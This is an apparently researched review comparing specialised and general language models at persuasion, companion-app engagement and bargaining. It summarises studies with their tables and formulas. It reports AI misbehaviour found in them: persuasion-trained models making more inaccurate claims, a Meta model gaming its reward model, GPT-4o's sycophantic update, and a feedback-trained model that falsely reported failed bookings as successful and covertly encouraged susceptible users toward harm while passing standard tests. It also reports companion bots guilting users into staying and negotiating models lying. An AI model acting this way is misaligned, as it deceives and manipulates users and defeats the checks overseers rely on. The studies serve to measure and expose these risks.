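Imitation did the opposite, raising the Llamas' accuracy by 4.9 points without making them significantly more persuasive.

To learn what a model built for maximum persuasion might do, the researchers used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, training and instructions. These moved people 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They averaged 22.1 claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or six to seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

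The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the large Llama to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Across the study's conditions, false claims didn't add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. AISI suggests that a model told to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using less reliable claims.

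A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Increasing a model's size is an expensive way to make it persuasive, but it apparently didn't cause the loss of accuracy that came with persuasion training. In the later contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some newer models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Developers can therefore influence how much accuracy is lost when they make a model persuasive.

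### Reinforcement learning with simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning could go further than filtering because it changes the model itself. But it requires feedback on a huge number of attempts, and conversations with people are slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore trained persuaders using other language models as listeners.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) based their training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. For example, suppose 30% of a seller's used cars are good, and buyers want at least a 50% chance of getting a good one. If the seller reveals nothing, nobody buys. If an inspector approves every good car and three in seven of the bad ones, 60% of the cars are approved. Half of those are good, so buyers will buy an approved car even if they know exactly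 how the inspector works.

In the experiments, a listener model rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7, and the persuader's reward depended on how far that rating moved. Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade an 8-billion-parameter Llama listener. The table shows how far different persuaders moved this listener's rating in three rounds of messages.

| Persuader | Average movement on the 7-point scale |
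|---|---|
| Llama 3B, before training | 0.21 |
| Llama 3B, after training | 0.38 |
| Llama 70B | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 |

In this test, training the smallest model to persuade brought it almost level with a model more than twenty times its size. It was still far behind DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general-purpose model.

The results depended heavily on the listener. When the listener was a small model from Mistral, even the untrained Llama 3B moved it 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama listener. After training, Llama 3B moved the Mistral listener 1.67 points, close to DeepSeek-R1's 1.81. Nobody knows which listener is more like a person. The only people in the study were 45 participants who judged whether the Llama listener's reactions in 149 transcripts were reasonable.

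By October 2026, a small specialist model had beaten larger general-purpose models at persuasion in simulation. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios about subjects such as healthcare, money and personal relationships. They gave each listener a hidden reason to resist, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure. They then trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to persuade these listeners.

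Their main innovation was to give the persuader feedback after every turn instead of only at the end. After each exchange, the software privately put three yes-or-no questions to the listener model, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. For each question, it subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and then averaged the three results to get a belief score, B. The reward for turn t was:

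reward = (B_t − B_(t−1)) / 2

For example, if the belief score rose from −0.4 to 0.2, the persuader earned 0.3. It also earned points at the end, the most for full acceptance and the fewest for rejection.

The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of the 120 test scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best general-purpose model tested, and 35.8% for a version of the small model trained without feedback after each turn. The trained model also led when GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 4.5 played the listener, so its advantage wasn't limited to the listener it trained on. It usually began by asking about the listener's concerns, then offered a concrete plan and asked for a decision.

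The trained model's lead depends partly on what counts as success. If conditional acceptances also count, it succeeded 73.3% of the time, against 61.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers doubled the weight on the feedback after each turn, full acceptances fell to 30%, although the listener's belief score rose about as much as before. As in the petition experiments with people, making a listener more favourable to an idea did not always get them to commit to it.

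Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the test doesn't show that the specialist would beat the best general-purpose models of 2026. The training method can't be used directly on people, because it requires access to the listener's internal probabilities. Liu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the skill carries over to human listeners.

### A test of training stages on people

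Dalmiere and colleagues' *Successive Training Stages*, also from October 2026, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. Some came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at three stages of training.

The researchers first trained the model on web pages about conspiracy theories, because it otherwise refused some requests to persuade. Next, they had it imitate persuasive arguments from a dataset published by Anthropic. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which changed people's minds more than the other. It works without a separate reward model. In this version, training minimises the average value of:

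(log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − log[π(l) / π_ref(l)] − 1 / (2τ))²

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities the model gives to the winning and losing arguments, π_ref is the model before this stage, and τ controls how large a change to aim for. If τ is 0.5, the target is 1, which means training aims to multiply the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by about 2.7.

| Text | Average change in attitude |
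|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same model after imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Imitation increased the change in attitude by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added almost nothing. In the *Science* study, by contrast, imitation failed and learning from measured success worked. The two studies started with very different models. Those in the *Science* study could chat and argue before imitation training. The conspiracy-trained model had been learning to write web pages, so imitation may simply have taught it what an argument looks like. The preference pairs came from the same dataset as the arguments it had just imitated, so they may have added little new information.

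On these figures, a small specialist moved readers about three times as far as a much larger general-purpose model. But GPT-4's result is suspiciously poor. It was given personal information about each reader and told to persuade, yet its texts did no better than neutral ones. In Hackenburg and Margetts's earlier experiment, but not here, GPT-4's messages raised support by about 5 or 6 points. Some of the paper's supplementary estimates also put GPT-4 ahead of the neutral text at every starting attitude examined, which is hard to reconcile with the equal averages. The researchers also didn't preregister the study. The study is reasonable evidence that imitation can improve a poorly prepared small model, but weak evidence that the improved model beats a good general-purpose one.

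### Would the result hold for the models of late 2026?

Every model in the *Science* study dates from 2025 or earlier, but the finding that post-training matters more than size probably still holds, because developers now rely heavily on post-training to improve their models. Tests on people also suggest that a model's developer matters. Chen and colleagues found much the same ranking in both their experiments, with Anthropic's Claude models first and xAI's Grok generally last. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best model in the contest with expert humans. Differences in post-training are a plausible reason, though neither study could test this.

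General ability doesn't explain well which models were most persuasive. Chen and colleagues report that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, yet it was the least persuasive of the four leading models in their second experiment. They still conclude that gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. That may be true over several years, but they didn't vary ability while keeping post-training the same, which the *Science* study did with its open models.

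The claim that a small trained model can match a leading one is more doubtful now, because the leading models have improved. The small Llama with a reward model moved people about 9 points, while the newer models in the contest with experts averaged 13.9 points with no persuasion training, close to the 15.9 points from the most persuasive combinations in the *Science* study. This comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different issues. Today's small models would also be a better starting point than Llama 3.1.

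Nor can a developer count on the cheap alternative to training, since the instruction to use facts and evidence backfired with GPT-5.

The biggest uncertainty is whether specialised training would still add much to the strongest models. The 0.63-point gain came from filtering, and the reinforcement learning studies trained only small models on simulated listeners. A better test would use reinforcement learning to train a leading model of late 2026 and a small one to persuade, then compare each with the version without that training in conversations with people. If the small model caught up, anyone with the right data could build a leading persuader. If the leading model pulled further ahead, companies with both the strongest models and the data to specialise them would have the most persuasive power.

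## Do small chatbots tuned for engagement keep users better than a larger general model?

Persuasion experiments usually involve a single conversation, but a companion app needs its users to return. Chai, which runs such an app, tested on its own users whether small chatbots tuned for engagement could compete with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's much larger general-purpose model. Each small chatbot alone was less engaging than GPT-3.5, but a mixture of three was more engaging.

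### Learning from the replies users rejected

Chai's 2023 system used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. Irvine and colleagues found that ordinary dialogue data made the chatbot bland. At each turn, a much smaller reward model picked one of four draft replies, as in the persuasion experiments.

The training labels came from users' behaviour. In one version, the last two replies before a user left counted as failures, as did any reply the user asked the app to rewrite. If a user asked for a rewrite of the third reply and left after the tenth, replies three, nine and ten were failures and the other seven were successes. Chai Research says in a blog post that it gets about 14 million rewrite requests a day, from 70 million replies.

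Chai then gave new users either the plain chatbot or one of three filtered versions, and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best version would have raised that to about 13%. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

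The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, perhaps because a bad reply can make someone quit the app, while a reply that invites an answer may only prolong a single conversation. The benefit also grew over the month, which makes novelty a less likely explanation.

Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added about 5. This favours companies with many users, as click data does in advertising. But every group in the 2023 retention test had the same underlying chatbot, so it couldn't show whether a small tuned model would keep users better than a large general one.

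### Three small models against GPT-3.5

*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later 30-day test in which Chai made that comparison. Separate groups of users talked to one of three small models (Pygmalion and Chai's own model, with 6 billion parameters each, and Vicuna, with 13 billion) or to GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion according to the paper. The three small models were given extra training on conversations, and a reward model filtered their replies. Another group talked to a "blended" system, which picked one of the three small models at random to write each reply. Each model could see what the others had written earlier in the conversation, so the models could influence one another's style.

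The researchers compared every group with the users of Pygmalion, using two ratios:

retention ratio = share of the test group active on a given day / share of the control group active that day

engagement ratio = share of the test group chatting at a given time / share of the control group chatting at that time

Suppose 10,000 people join each group. On day 20, 800 people in the control group and 1,000 in the test group use the app. Retention is 8% and 10%, so the retention ratio is 1.25. Engagement depends on both how many people return and how long they stay, so if the test group's active users also spend 20% longer chatting, the engagement ratio is 1.25 × 1.2, or 1.5.

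On day 20, each small model alone had lower engagement than GPT-3.5, but the blended system had higher engagement and retention. A blended reply also needed about a twentieth of the computation of a GPT-3.5 reply, by the paper's estimate.

In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI*, Chai founder William Beauchamp explains blending with the example of a smart model and a funny one. If each writes half the replies, the user gets a chatbot that is both smart and funny.

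This test compares the systems directly on user behaviour, but it doesn't show that tuning for engagement beats general ability. All three small models had that tuning, and each on its own lost to GPT-3.5. Only the blended system beat it, and Chai didn't test a blend of untuned models, GPT-3.5 with a reward model, or GPT-3.5 blended with another model. If users mainly liked the variety, adding GPT-3.5 to the blend might have worked even better.

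GPT-3.5 was also at a disadvantage because it wasn't tuned for companionship. Beauchamp says that Chai's early news and recipe bots attracted nobody, while a therapist bot kept its first 20 users chatting for an average of 20 minutes. An assistant built for general tasks may suit Chai's users poorly. Speed could matter too, since delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3% in the 2023 experiments. Lu and colleagues don't report how quickly GPT-3.5 answered through OpenAI's servers.

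Chai ran the study and has a commercial interest in a result that favours small, cheap models. The paper gives the size of each group as 5,000 users in one passage and at least 10,000 in another, and its summary table has no margins of error. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how a small companion model would compare with a leading model of late 2026.

Chai has since moved to faster tests. Beauchamp says about 5,000 users now rate each new model, so a test takes roughly three hours instead of 30 days. That lets a small team try more than 100 models a week, but quick ratings may not predict who will still be using the app a month later. In 2023, reward models trained on star ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%, far less than reward models trained on whether people kept chatting.

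### Meta's comparison with GPT-4o

A later comparison comes from Meta, which lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model tuned to make these chats engaging. The model was built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so it was much larger than Chai's.

Before the public launch in July 2024, human evaluators compared several versions of Meta's model with GPT-4o. The third version won 37.4% of the comparisons and the seventh won 46.2%, so tuning had brought the model close to the general-purpose one but not yet ahead of it. This fits Chai's finding that a single tuned model lost to GPT-3.5, although Meta's evaluators were judging replies rather than deciding whether to return to an app.

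After the launch, Meta compared new versions only with its own earlier ones. In week-long tests on real users, seven of eight versions increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much they used them. Some of the improvement came from new features. In one version, a main source of the gains was letting the model send pictures without being asked. The later versions may have overtaken the GPT-4o of 2024, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

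The tuning reduced the model's general ability. By the seventh version, it scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from.

The twelfth version also shows how engagement training can fail. Meta's reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, yet people used the characters slightly less. The new version had learned to get high scores from the reward model, partly by using far more emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

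Meta's researchers also decided not to train the model directly on thumbs-up reactions. Users often gave these at the end of a chat, while exchanging thanks and good nights with the chatbot, so training on them would teach the model to flatter.

### When a general assistant learns from approval

OpenAI had a similar problem with its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, even though it hadn't designed the model as a companion. The update had added users' ratings to the training signals.

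According to OpenAI, the update did well on its standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

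The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published that week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

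OpenAI doesn't say it was trying to keep people chatting longer. The update also changed several things at once, so it isn't clear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

An experiment on Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, isolates the effect better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave to earning heart reactions. Real users gave the moderate version 9.7% more hearts than the version that gave them no weight, and gave the strongest version 28% more. Since users give a heart to about one reply in 1,000, the larger gain is about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

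The replies became more positive and "bubbly", while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers trained the model too much this way, it began adding needless affectionate goodbyes, because people often give hearts as they leave. The researchers had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. But this is only a correlation, and people who already like an assistant will probably both give hearts and return.

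A fairly small change in rewards can therefore move a general-purpose model towards a companion app's objective. The change also happens in a product that people use for work, medical questions and personal advice.

### Can training on feedback produce manipulation?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model to win approval could lead to worse behavior than flattery. They trained a small Llama model on the ratings that simulated users gave its replies. Other language models played all the users.

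In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described temptations such as drug use or theft, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. The model learned to write such replies despite its earlier safety training.

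Williams and colleagues' model learned to encourage the users who rewarded encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users. It identified them from their background descriptions and continued to behave well with nearly everyone else. Telling users apart in this way earns more good ratings. If 98 of 100 users approve of sound advice and two approve of encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 good ratings, while one that can tell the users apart can get all 100.

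Such targeting is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users. Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking.

The researchers built the reward for harmful replies into the simulation, so the study can't show how often real feedback would reward them. The background descriptions of susceptible users usually hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the researchers report that the effect didn't rely on these hints. The more informative finding is that a simple training method overrode the model's safety training and taught it to identify and manipulate the few susceptible users. Williams and colleagues didn't repeat the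 experiment with real people because of cost and ethical problems.

### Keeping people from saying goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular commercial companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They used GPT-4o to write the user's side of short conversations, sent each app 200 goodbyes, and checked whether the replies used guilt, neediness or another emotional tactic to delay the exit.

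PolyBuzz did so 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did.

Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such tactics, although its 2023 training method might seem likely to encourage them. The method counts the last reply in a conversation as a failure, and a reply that accepts a goodbye is usually the last. The audit can't show why the rates differ, because an app's replies depend on its instructions and characters as well as its training.

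To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with one of six prepared messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
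| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every tactic prolonged conversations, but even the best added less than a minute and a half. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. In a sample of people who replied to the manipulative messages, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the chatbot's messages were needy or coercive. As in Chai's 2023 test, what prolongs a conversation may do little for retention, or even harm it.

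The companion in this experiment was a general-purpose model, and the researchers supplied its farewell. An operator can therefore add such a tactic without collecting engagement data or training a model.

Two studies from 2026 look at users' longer-term relationships with chatbots. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship, so that they act in ways that benefit the product instead of themselves. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* argues that spending time with a companion can increase emotional reliance, which leads people to spend more time with it. This is plausible, but neither study measures how much a particular kind of training contributes to these effects.

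Much of the pressure to stay also comes from the app around the model. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five widely used companion apps and found manipulative design in all of them. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games, for example, and HiWaifu suggests similar characters whenever a user closes a chat. The study didn't measure how these features affect retention, but they could help a companion app keep users longer than a general assistant even if its language model were worse. Chai's tests avoid this problem because everyone in them used the same app.

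## Do purpose-built bargaining programs get better deals than language models?

Bargaining is easier to score than engagement or opinion because researchers can count what each side gains from a deal. In a simple trading game, a purpose-built program did better than both language models and people. Small language models trained to bargain have also beaten much larger general-purpose ones. But in most of these tests, programs bargained only with other programs, and a person may reject an offer that a program would accept.

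### The chip game

Qian and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, using a chip-trading game in which people, language models and the purpose-built program all started from the same positions. The 216 human participants played in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has a private, random value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. Players take turns proposing three trades each, and the other two decide separately whether to accept. If both accept, one is picked at random to make the trade. Players can't send messages.

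Suppose green chips are worth $0.50 each to both Ana and Ben, while blue chips are worth $0.20 each to Ana and $0.90 each to Ben. Ben offers Ana five green chips for five blue ones. If she accepts, Ana gives up chips worth $1.00 to her and receives chips worth $2.50, a gain of $1.50. Ben gives up chips worth $2.50 to him and receives chips worth $4.50, a gain of $2.00.

The program makes the offer with the highest expected gain:

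expected gain = own gain if the trade happens × probability that at least one player accepts

It assumes that players accept any trade that leaves them better off. Suppose it has Ben's chips and values, the only colours are green and blue, and nobody has made an offer yet. The table shows three of the offers it could make for ten blue chips.

| Green chips offered | Gain if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain |
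|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $5.50 | 48% | $2.63 |
| 9 | $4.50 | 63% | $2.82 |
| 10 | $4.00 | 69% | $2.77 |

The program would offer nine. If both players refuse, it rules out any blue value below $0.45 for either of them, because a player with such a value would have gained from the trade. It then spreads the probability over the remaining values and recalculates. If it has no other new information, its best next offer is ten green chips for eight blue ones.

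Qian and colleagues scored each group by its total gain, as a share of the largest gain possible if the players knew one another's values and nobody ended up worse off.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built program | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |

The program's lead over people and GPT-4o is statistically significant with three or four colours, but not with two. Having the models draft several offers and then choose one made little difference.

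The program played only copies of itself, GPT-4o played only GPT-4o, and people played only people, so the scores don't show who would win a mixed game. Group totals also don't show how generous each player was. When another player accepted its offer in the three-colour game, GPT-4o typically gave 1.6 chips for each one it received and gained $0.44 on average, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for the program. GPT-4o loses little by being generous when every other player is equally generous, but it would probably lose heavily against the program.

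The program had an advantage too, because it was built to expect opponents to accept every profitable trade, and these opponents did. A person who values blue chips at $0.40 would gain $0.50 from the nine-for-ten offer, but might refuse it because it looks unfair. The program would then rule out her true value and offer her a better trade next time. People who refuse unfair offers could therefore do better against the program than its score suggests.

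Both language models date from May 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini. Both did worse than GPT-4o, and about 90% of their offers swapped one chip for another.

### GPT-5 against business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students at an elite American business school negotiate with GPT-5 by text at the end of a negotiation course. Each side had private information about what it wanted and what it would get if the talks failed. The researchers call the combined gain from a deal the "pie", and measured each side's share. For example, if a buyer would pay up to $500,000 for a building and the seller would accept $400,000, the pie is $100,000. A price of $440,000 gives the buyer 60% of it.

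That is close to the average result when GPT-5 haggled with students over the price of a property. Across 68 negotiations, it captured 60.3% of the value being divided. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the test can't show whether it would have done as well selling.

The other task was a job negotiation over several issues, in which both sides can gain by giving way on what matters less to them, as when the candidate cares most about location and the recruiter about salary. The students had coaching in this skill immediately beforehand. Across 40 negotiations, they got 53.8% of the value being divided and GPT-5 got 46.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students may still have had a real but modest advantage, since 40 negotiations are too few to rule one out.

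GPT-5 used additional software, called scaffolding, in all the job negotiations and about half of the property ones. One part tracked what the other side seemed to want, and another planned goals and tactics for each round. In the property negotiations, GPT-5 beat the students with or without the scaffolding, which made no significant difference to its share.

Scaffolding helped some other models much more. In a similar job negotiation, the researchers had each model negotiate with a copy of itself, and compared the combined value both sides got with the highest possible total.

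| Negotiators | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |
| Pairs of students | 87.4% | – |

A test without scaffolding would therefore show GPT-5 near its best but underestimate the other three. But in negotiations over several issues, scaffolding lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating the value of deals from 80.0% to 56.8%, perhaps because the model had more text to keep track of.

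Some of the models' success may come from dishonesty. Zhu and colleagues measured how often models lied when negotiating with one another, using an AI judge that they checked against human ratings. The rate was about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, and models often lied more when price was the only issue. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the value being negotiated. This is a correlation, but it suggests that scoring negotiations only on money may reward deception.

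### How close are newer models to a rational negotiator?

PieArena had no purpose-built program, but for some situations economists can calculate what perfectly rational negotiators would do. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used such a calculation to judge nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations.

In the scenario, a shop buys stock from a supplier. The shop knows whether demand will be high or low, but the supplier doesn't. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best available given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and both sides update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

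Delay reduces the value of a deal:

value = profit × δ^(round − 1)

Here δ measures patience. A profit of $100 agreed in round three is worth $81 with a δ of 0.9, but only $16 with a δ of 0.4. The table compares the models, grouped by general capability, with the benchmark.

| Negotiators | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | Share after the cost of delay | Loss-making contracts |
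|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | None |
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

More capable models found nearly all the available surplus and did not accept contracts that lost money for one side. General ability has therefore closed much of the gap with purpose-built programs, at least in this game. But the flagship models took the longest to agree, so they did no better than the weakest group once delay was penalized.

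Liang and Xu treat the discount for delay as a stress test, since a round between two language models takes only seconds. The undiscounted share is more relevant to a company whose software can negotiate all night, but the discounted share matters if a manager must approve every offer.

A model can also create a large surplus without getting a good share of it. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, was about as good as the other flagships at creating surplus, but kept only 27% of it when selling to them.

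In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues compared nine language model variants directly with programs trained by reinforcement learning and with simple rule-based strategies. The players divided up items that each valued differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best balance of total gain and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. But a rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models, so even a simple opponent may be able to take advantage of a model that is too willing to compromise.

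This willingness seems to be common. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of language models with people in strategic games and finds that the models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical prediction. Most of the studies' abstracts don't report the size of the difference in a form that can be combined across studies.

### Knowing what the other side wants

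A language model can understand its opponent well and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, they gave one side a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

When only the seller had the summary, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. A score of 0 is no better than walking away, and 1 is the ideal deal. The summary should have helped the seller, because a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a particular colour can offer it in return for a higher price.

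The models' written reasoning shows that they usually understood the other side's priorities. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without demanding anything valuable in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

The researchers then required both sides to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient. When both sides knew each other's preferences, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the models didn't connect them into a plan.

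The chip program, by contrast, can't understand a sentence, but it uses every acceptance or refusal to calculate a better offer. Cosentino and colleagues repeated their main experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another model from 2025, so the language model's weakness isn't limited to Qwen, though later models may have less of it.

### Training a model to haggle

Training might teach a language model to use what it knows. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first held a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 captured the most surplus and completed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, then made concessions quickly enough to close the deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the fastest concessions as a buyer, yet it completed the fewest deals and captured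 the smallest share of the surplus.

The researchers then trained two small Qwen models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning.

Imitation made the models bargain harder. When the smaller model bought from GPT-4.1, its share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 22.4% to 40.8%, and it completed more deals. But when the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, the proportion of possible deals it completed fell from 97.3% to 49.3%, and it gained less overall. Its surplus share multiplied by its deal rate was about 38% before training (39.4% × 97.3%). After imitation, it was at most about 34% (68% × 49.3%), because no seller captured more than 68% of the surplus in any price range.

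Reinforcement learning then undid most of these changes. The smaller model's share as a buyer fell back to 20.4%, and the larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99.0%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. The outcome reward was positive for any profitable deal and zero for both walking away and accepting a loss, so the models learned to close deals even when holding out would have been wiser.

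Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a reward that punished bad deals. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from another language model, and scored each completed purchase as:

reward = (buyer's budget − price) / |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

If the budget is $50, the seller's cost is $30 and the price is $36, the reward is 14/20, or 0.7. If the budget is lower than the seller's cost, any deal gives a negative reward, while walking away gives zero. The model also lost a full point whenever it offered more than its budget.

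Before training, the model usually opened with an offer close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower, but then many negotiations ended in deadlock. With more training, it learned to support its low offers with arguments and to make concessions when necessary.

The trained model captured significantly more surplus than general-purpose models over ten times its size. It also did well against hostile sellers and against stronger ones it had not met in training. The comparison is direct but covers only one outcome. The better reward is a plausible reason why reinforcement learning worked here and failed in Bergemann and colleagues' study, but the two studies also used different models, opponents and rules.

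Training also helps in a harder task. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller to negotiate with several buyers at once. The seller could send only a limited number of messages, so it had to choose between looking for buyers who could pay more and pressing the best one so far. Leading general-purpose models tended to focus on the highest early bid. The trained seller learned to test what other buyers could pay, and earned substantially more.

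All the opponents in these training studies were language models. Opening prices strongly influenced the car negotiations, so a model that learns to open aggressively may be exploiting a weakness of other models. People are also influenced by opening offers, but they can take offence at a very low one or buy elsewhere.

### From a good offer to an accepted one

A bargainer can increase its expected gain by choosing a better offer or by making the other side more willing to accept the same offer. The chip program can only choose a better offer. Its nine-for-ten offer had a 63% chance of acceptance and an expected gain of $2.82. If a good explanation raised that chance to 80%, the expected gain would be $3.60, which is more than the program could achieve by changing the numbers in its first offer.

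Language models should have an advantage in negotiations where tone matters. In MIT's negotiation competition, held in February 2025, people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which bargained with one another over a chair, a rental contract and a job in more than 180,000 negotiations. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warm, empathetic agents generally did better than cold or ruthless ones. Aggressive agents sometimes got excellent terms, but they more often failed to reach a deal. The overall winner worked through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making offers.

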